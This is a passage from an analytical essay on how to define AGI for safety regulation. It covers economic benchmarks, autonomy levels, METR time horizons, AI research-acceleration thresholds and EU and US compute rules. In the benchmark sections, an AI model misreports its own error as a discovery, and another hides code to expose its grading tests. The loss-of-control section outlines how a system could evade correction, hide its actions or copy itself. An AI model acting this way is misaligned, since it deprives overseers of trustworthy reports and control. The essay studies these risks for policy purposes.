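Epoch's tests of its own work support this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Both still failed, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

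One of Astra's mistakes shows why such work is hard to use without supervision. In a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. The researchers had already removed the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

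A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

Some researchers think broad coverage of the economy is the wrong goal. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can make good use of the strongest models. Its test covers areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. This choice of fields makes sense for an investor, but it doesn't test the Charter's definition, because a system could earn a trillion dollars in those fields and still be worse than people at most paid work.

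### Earnings come late

A safety rule based on actual economic value would often apply too late. Companies need time to change procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators before a new technology affects their output. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They call adoption and economic growth lagging indicators, and developed GDPval partly to measure what models can do before businesses use them widely.

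The delay could also end suddenly. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI has a limited economic effect while its work needs correction, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. When a model can do a task without correction, employers can hand over the whole task. Revenue might therefore grow little as a model improves from 65% to 95% of the required standard, then grow a lot with the last 5%, so a regulator who watched only revenue would have little warning.

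Developers can test a system's potential to produce economic value before they release it. The 2023 Microsoft contract also referred to potential, since it required only the *ability* to generate profits, but a court would have had to guess about prices, customers and competitors. A test such as GDPval replaces most of that guesswork with direct comparisons of finished work.

Tests of potential can still understate or overstate a system's ability. Poor instructions and software make a system look weaker than it is, and GPT-5's success rate on GDPval rose by five percentage points when researchers improved both. An automated judge can make a system look stronger than it is, as the Center for AI Safety found when its judge nearly tripled GPT-5.5's success rate. A legal threshold would need rules for the instructions, the software and the judging. The most reliable judges are human professionals,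 who are slow and expensive.

A more serious problem is that the most dangerous abilities may contribute little to an average across the economy. Astra failed more than half of AutomationBench but got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A law that required safeguards only for models that passed most of AutomationBench would have exempted Astra, even though OpenAI had found that the model met the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

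### Gato's market value

Gato could perform hundreds of tasks but had almost no market value, so it ranks much lower on the economic test than on a simple count of tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, but hardly any employer would pay for average play. If S is weighted by wages, those games and the hundreds of virtual rooms Gato learned to navigate add almost nothing.

Gato would almost certainly score zero on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. It could process only 1,024 tokens at once, while some GDPval tasks include up to 17 reference files. It also could not produce a spreadsheet or a 3D model, and its written replies were often wrong.

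Gato's most marketable skill was stacking blocks with a robot arm, which resembles some factory work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would not measure this skill, because both cover only digital work. This omission matters little for Gato, which failed at stacking too often to be useful. It matters more for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which did plainly valuable work, placing parts on a Mercedes-Benz production line with 96% success.

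An economic trigger would have exempted Gato, which is reasonable for such a weak system. But Gato's earnings would have been poor evidence of its weakness, because DeepMind never offered it for sale. The internal OpenAI model that generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof also had no customers, yet it was more capable than Astra.

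## Autonomy as the test

OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous," but people use that word for three things. It can mean that a system acts in a closed loop, observing the result of each action and choosing the next without a person in between. It can mean that a system is able to complete a long task unaided, which takes planning and the ability to notice and repair mistakes. Or it can mean that a system has permission to act without approval, for example to spend a company's money. A thermostat has a closed loop and permission but cannot do a long task. A coding agent may be capable of a week's work and still have to ask before it runs each command.

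Gato was autonomous only in that it acted in a closed loop. It chose nearly twenty commands a second for the robot arm, which left no time for a person to approve them. But stacking a block is a short task, and Gato's context was too small to keep track of a long one. DeepMind's researchers chose its tasks, and it had no authority to act outside their experiments. A safety rule for every system that acts in a closed loop would cover Gato, but it would also cover simple devices such as most thermostats.

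### The six Levels of Autonomy

Morris and colleagues describe autonomy by how people and AI share the work. For each level, they also predict how capable a system must be before people are likely to use it successfully in that way:

| Level | Who does what | Example | Ability likely to be enough | A risk it introduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None | None from AI |
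| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Reading a sign with a translation app | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarizing a set of documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI set goals and share tasks as equals | Training at chess with an AI opponent | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Emotional attachment to AI |
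| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person gives feedback or does subtasks | Using AI to make scientific discoveries | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | A personal assistant that runs itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | AI pursuing the wrong goals |

Morris and colleagues write that progress in capability "unlocks" these levels without determining which one people choose. The word can mislead, because people can still give a weak system full autonomy. The predictions are about when each level of autonomy will work well, and a system that is not ready may be dangerous because it works badly. Level 5 has another problem as a safety trigger, because Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at this level can act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when needed. Read literally, a rule for Level 5 systems would exempt an unsupervised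 system that pursued the wrong goal.

Autonomy depends partly on what a system is permitted to do, so a rule based only on the model can miss it. Suppose a company sells the same model in two products. One drafts payments for an accountant to approve, and the other sends them overnight without approval. Any test of the model alone would give the same result for both, although an error in the second product could empty an account before anyone noticed.

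A regulator could address this by placing duties on whoever deploys the model, or by testing every model as if it had the most autonomy a user could give it. The second approach suits models whose weights anyone can download, since any competent programmer can run such a model in a loop. Neither approach works if it begins only at release, because developers use their own models as agents long before then.

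### METR's time horizon

Testers can measure autonomy by the length of the tasks a system completes unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. The paper came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model may finish them much faster, because the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model runs.

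METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how testers estimate it. They pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks, they have to rely on an expert's guess.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time people needed. The curve can be written as:

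p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model has a 94% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 64-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore four hours.

The 50% horizon has grown very quickly:

| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% time horizon |
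|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About one working week |

In 2025 Wijk and colleagues found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. The latest estimates come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The figure for Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months come from The Information's account of their results, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

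METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. In January 2026 it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most results stayed within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that the new set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and explains that few of the tasks were long enough to tell the best models apart. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer.

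### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. Most jobs also involve other people, partly stated goals and knowledge of earlier work. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, not by an employee who knows the project. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth in these areas, but the horizons themselves differed widely.

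For the November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but this is much harder when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

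Equal multiples of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

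Cheating also complicates the estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. If testers count cheating as failure, a model that cheats more gets a shorter horizon and looks less autonomous. A safety trigger based only on the horizon would then make scrutiny of that model less likely, even though its tendency to break the rules is a reason to watch it more closely.

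### Autonomy in AI research as a threshold

Developers worry especially about AI that does AI research, because it could help build a more capable successor, which could then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement. Three leading laboratories have written thresholds for it into their safety policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the version of Anthropic's threshold that took effect in July 2026. The other entries below come from the 2025 editions of the OpenAI and DeepMind policies:

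| Policy | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Speed, observed or forecast |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Usefulness |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent exists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability, or observed speed |
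| DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Observed speed |
| DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Ability to work without people |

Only DeepMind's automation threshold and the superhuman agent in OpenAI's policy directly concern what AI can do by itself. A company could cross the speed thresholds for automated research without having an autonomous researcher, if AI made its staff fast enough while they still approved every experiment. It is still sensible for a safety policy to cover this case, because faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, whoever directs the research.

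This distinction had already come up in METR's May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also criticized the use of a small staff survey, since its earlier research had found that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

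### Anthropic's November finding

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report, which acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less certain in a fuller version that it kept private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was just below two and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, which no measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish from 2.

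METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a fuller estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

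METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

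METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would then account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which would bring the rate to about 1.7 by itself. That would miss a threshold that required AI alone to double progress. Anthropic's policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI, which is easier to establish.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR was at least free to disclose that the redactions affected its findings.

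In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed it.

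Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it reported that it had. It based this finding on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allowed this because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic could therefore act without conceding that METR was right about July. But the same wording makes the August report harder to defend. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and its models were still improving, so it had good reason to expect to meet the threshold soon.

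### How much of the research AI does

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work that researchers do. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows as before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, research output R depends on labor L and experiment computing power C:

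R = √(L × C)

If C is unchanged, making R two to three times as large requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's employees informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to her estimate, but METR's objection to the staff survey applies to these reports too. The tenfold figure also depends on giving labor and experiments equal weight. If experiments mattered more, the required gain in labor would be larger.

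Even so, the models had not replaced Anthropic's researchers. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern." OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

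The follow-up that November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents finished tasks without help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

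These figures are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. Astra reaches a 50% success rate at about 40 hours on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's agents fell slightly short of 50% on internal tasks a tenth as long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate and finds that horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

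Naam is right that forecasters should not treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. But METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, so the gap doesn't show that its measurements are wrong. The gap doesn't show that progress is slow either, since OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months. A safety trigger set at "40 hours" therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the tasks.

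### Triggers that rely on forecasts

A trigger based on a forecast can give a developer time to act. This is the main attraction of Anthropic's threshold, as it was of the two-year forecast in OpenAI's Charter. If better security takes six months to install, a company that waits until it observes the dangerous ability will spend six months without that security.

Forecasts can also underestimate AI, and recent ones have tended to. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at year's end was 24 hours, and by March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. A trigger that depended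 on these experts' forecasts would have applied too late.

The opposite error is also possible. Mowshowitz points out that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. The extrapolation could fail if experiments run short of computing power or if the parts of research that rely heavily on judgment remain hard to automate. A developer that stopped work after every such forecast would sometimes do so unnecessarily, and its competitors might continue.

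An observable threshold set below the dangerous level can provide early warning without asking anyone for a prediction. Suppose a company wants six months to prepare before its models can complete tasks that take people 160 hours. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in six months, so the company should start preparing when it reaches 50 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the company could wait until 88 hours. DeepMind's framework similarly sets "alert thresholds" intended to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Choosing the margin still requires an assumption about the rate of progress, but outsiders can see the assumption and check the measurement.

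Who makes the forecast matters more when nobody can check it. Anthropic wrote its threshold, held the evidence and decided when the threshold was met. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 that September, but stated that it was collecting evidence on AI research and not verifying compliance with any particular threshold. A forecast-based trigger would be much harder to delay if an outside body had access to the full evidence and the authority to decide.

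### Why autonomy makes loss of control possible

Safety researchers pay attention to autonomy mainly because they worry that people could lose control of AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one of the most detailed versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which concerns highly capable systems that can make plans and understand their situation. In outline, the reasoning runs as follows:

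1. People will give some AI systems long tasks and permission to act without approval, because checking every step is expensive.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from what people intended.
3. Avoiding correction will often help such a system reach its goal, since it cannot finish if someone shuts it down.
4. Some systems will be able to avoid correction, for example by hiding what they are doing or copying themselves to other computers.
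5. People will not notice and regain control before the damage becomes irreversible.

The first premise already describes AI research at OpenAI, at least for tasks that take a few hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating offers some support for the second, because the model pursued a high score instead of doing the task as the testers wanted. But breaking the rules of a software test is very different from resisting shutdown. The third premise requires a system that keeps a goal over time and understands that people might intervene, and even then a developer might succeed in training it to accept correction. The fourth depends on the system's abilities and the security around it. The fifth is the hardest to assess, because people might learn from smaller failures first.

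Autonomy gives a system more opportunities to do harm before anyone can intervene. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmful and an agent takes 10,000 actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If a person reviewed every action and stopped 99% of the harmful ones, the chance that at least one gets through would fall to about 1%. A deceptive system would increase the risk by acting harmfully when nobody was looking.

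Withdrawing permission would undermine the argument's first premise, whatever the system's goals. But approval helps only if the person understands what they are approving. Someone who receives hundreds of requests an hour will soon accept them unread, and a persuasive system could talk a careful reviewer into a bad decision. A deployment can then satisfy a rule that requires human approval while the AI makes nearly all the decisions.

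### Harm without autonomy

An AI system with no autonomy can still enable great harm, because a person can supply the goal and carry out the steps. Morris and colleagues expect risks below the Expert AGI level to come more from human actions, including deliberate misuse, than from AI acting by itself. A chatbot that explained how to make a dangerous pathogen would be only a consultant on their autonomy scale, because it would just answer questions while the person asking did the laboratory work.

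A defender of the autonomy test could reply that people have always been able to misuse information, and that only autonomous AI creates the new problem of a technology that resists correction. This is a good reason to treat loss of control as a separate danger, but not a reason to exempt the chatbot. If the chatbot gave thousands of people an ability that used to take years of training, there would be more possible attackers, even though every attack still needed a human. Requiring human approval for each step would not help, because the attacker would be the one approving it.

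## Generality and training compute in law

The laws now in force in the European Union and California both describe generality in words, set a numerical threshold for training compute, and place duties on the company that develops or supplies the model. Neither law depends on how autonomously a model acts, so both could cover a chatbot that explained how to make a pathogen, which a rule based on autonomy would exempt.

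### What makes a model general-purpose in the EU

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition combines task breadth with a minimum depth ("competently") and leaves out autonomy and economic value. The Act does not list the tasks, specify how many tasks make a range "wide", or set a standard of competence, so its definition has the same gaps as Legg's definition of AGI.

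Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that a model has significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters (weights) and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. In self-supervised training, the right answers come from the data itself rather than from human labels. The usual example is predicting the next word of a web page. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties on their own.

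The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a practical test, under which a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. The Commission explains that developers typically use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

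Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP only after about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can therefore exceed the recital's billion parameters and still fall far short of the guidelines' threshold, as DeepMind did with Gato.

The Commission first considered a threshold of 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that when the guidelines appeared, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the final threshold of 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be above it.

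The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission enforces the rules for these models and bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Developers therefore know the test, the threshold and who will apply them, while OpenAI's Charter does not provide all three.

### Language as a substitute for breadth

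The guidelines use the kind of output a model produces as a substitute for measuring task breadth directly, which would require the Commission to choose hundreds of tasks and a pass mark for each. A person can describe almost any intellectual task in words, and the result is often words too, such as a translation, a contract or a computer program. A model that generates language can move between these tasks without changing the kind of output it produces, while a chess engine can only produce chess moves.

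Images and video are less versatile, but a model that makes them from text can produce a logo, a floor plan or a forged photograph on request. The Commission chose these outputs because they allow flexible generation of content across many distinct tasks. The test requires only one of them, so it separates generality from the number of modalities a model handles, and a text-only model can qualify.

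The substitute fails when a model produces language for only one purpose. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP to transcribe speech. It generates text, so it meets both parts of the test, but it is not a general-purpose AI model if transcription is all it can do competently. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, who called the two paragraphs containing this example probably the most important in the guidelines. They matter because they give the Act's wording priority over the compute threshold. The law firm Freshfields says the same reasoning excludes models that only sharpen images.

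Conversely, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can still be general-purpose if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so the developer of a small but versatile model cannot rely on the compute figure alone.

The guidelines' test does not include motor commands in its list of outputs. Gemini Robotics 2.5 performed more than 200 physical tasks, but a robot model that could produce only movements would fail the test, however many machines it could control. The Commission could still decide that such a model was general enough, but it would then have to assess the model's range of tasks directly, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

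### The duties and the 10²⁵ presumption

The Act places its duties on the provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limitations to companies that build products with it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they meet certain conditions. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and only for the changes it made.

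These are mainly transparency duties, and none of them requires the provider to test for dangerous abilities. That duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which have abilities equal to or greater than those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice, the two thresholds create three groups of models that generate language:

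| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Not general-purpose, unless the model is unusually versatile | None under these rules |
| Above 10²³, up to 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | General-purpose with systemic risk | The same, plus safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

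Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put the model in the middle group. Tripling the training text would move it to the top group. Its provider would then have to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider would also have to reduce the risks it found. The European Commission says such risks include loss of control over the model.

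A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

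The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the factors it must consider, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and its number of users. These factors cover much that training compute does not measure. Most have no thresholds, although the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The Commission would also have to notice a model below 10²⁵ FLOP first, because its provider would have no duty to report it.

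The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act, mainly concerned separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and left both compute thresholds unchanged.

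### Gato under the EU test

Reed and colleagues published enough detail to calculate Gato's training compute. They trained it for 1 million steps, and each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

Tokens = 1,000,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 5.2 × 10¹¹

Compute = 6 × (1.18 × 10⁹ weights) × (5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about 27 times below the guidelines' threshold. It would also have been below the 10²² FLOP in the draft.

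The hardware provides a check on this result. Gato's training took about four days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips, each with a maximum speed of about 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At full speed, they could have done about 1.1 × 10²² operations in that time. The estimate of 3.7 × 10²¹ implies that the chips ran at about a third of their maximum speed, which is realistic. Even the full-speed total would have been only about a ninth of the threshold.

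This calculation leaves out the compute used to produce Gato's training data, most of which was recorded from specialist programs that had learned their own tasks. Recital 111 of the Act counts synthetic data generation as part of training, so the compute used to run those programs might count toward Gato's total, and someone could argue that the compute used to train them should count too. But the programs would have had to use 26 times as much compute as Gato itself to reach 10²³ FLOP, which is unlikely because they mostly played simple games or moved simulated bodies.

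Gato's ability to generate language and its 1.18 billion weights, which exceed the billion in recital 98, support treating it as general-purpose despite its low compute. But the recital also requires self-supervision at scale, and Reed and colleagues describe Gato's training as purely supervised because the network learned to copy expert actions. A lawyer could defend either description because the distinction is slight. Gato predicted the next action in a recording just as a language model predicts the next word in a text, and no human had to label the recordings or the text.

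Gato's competence is a bigger obstacle than its training method. The guidelines' exception for models below the threshold requires a model to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Many of the tasks Gato succeeded at were set in similar virtual rooms or were variations on the same physical exercises, and it conversed poorly. A reasonable regulator would probably conclude that Gato could attempt a wide range of tasks but wasn't competent enough at those outside games and simulated control.

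DeepMind would have had no duties under the Act for Gato in any case. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and DeepMind never released Gato. Internal use can count as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights, but DeepMind's experiments with Gato met neither condition.

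The result could change if DeepMind trained a larger version on the same 604 tasks and sold access to it. With six times as many weights and five times as many tokens, training would take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to meet the indicative test. The Commission would then start by presuming that the model was general-purpose, even though it was trained on no more tasks than Gato. The larger model would probably be more competent, which would give the change some justification, but the compute figure alone would not prove greater competence.

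### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar but takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the legislature did so in 2026.

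SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad dataset, designed for "generality of output," and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is also a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of frontier models have more or fewer duties depending on their revenue.

| | EU rules on systemic risk | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
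|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Significant generality and competent performance of many distinct tasks | Broad data, general output and adaptability to many tasks | Close to California's wording |
| Compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption the provider can contest | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's revenue | No minimum | Full duties above $500 million a year | Full duties above $500 million a year |
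| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, with faster notice of immediate danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American wording on generality is easier to satisfy than the EU's, because California requires a model to be *adaptable* to many tasks, while the EU requires it to be *capable of competently performing* them. Gato could plausibly be a foundation model under SB 53, since its data and outputs were varied and engineers could retrain it for new tasks. But its training compute was about 27,000 times below the 10²⁶ threshold, so neither state's law would have covered it.

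SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model they release, covering basic facts such as its intended uses, languages and kinds of output. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarize the results of their assessments. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's version adds a supervisory office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

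These laws rely on disclosure. A large developer in California chooses its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and explains how it will respond if a model reaches them, and the attorney general can seek penalties if the developer breaks its published commitments. The law doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

SB 53 covers some models before they go on sale. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally. This requirement would apply to a system such as the unreleased model behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

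The revenue threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, and few companies without large revenues can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. But revenue, like other measures of economic value, can trigger safety requirements too late, because investors can fund a company that sells nothing. If such a company trained a frontier model, California would require it to issue a transparency report on release and to report serious incidents, but not to publish a safety framework.

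The federal government could still override the states. In a December 2025 executive order, the White House (2025) told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. SB 53 is an unlikely target for that provision because it requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, not to change a model's answers. The order also called for a recommendation on federal legislation, which is a more serious threat to both laws because Congress can override state law, which the president cannot do alone.

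### How well compute tracks ability

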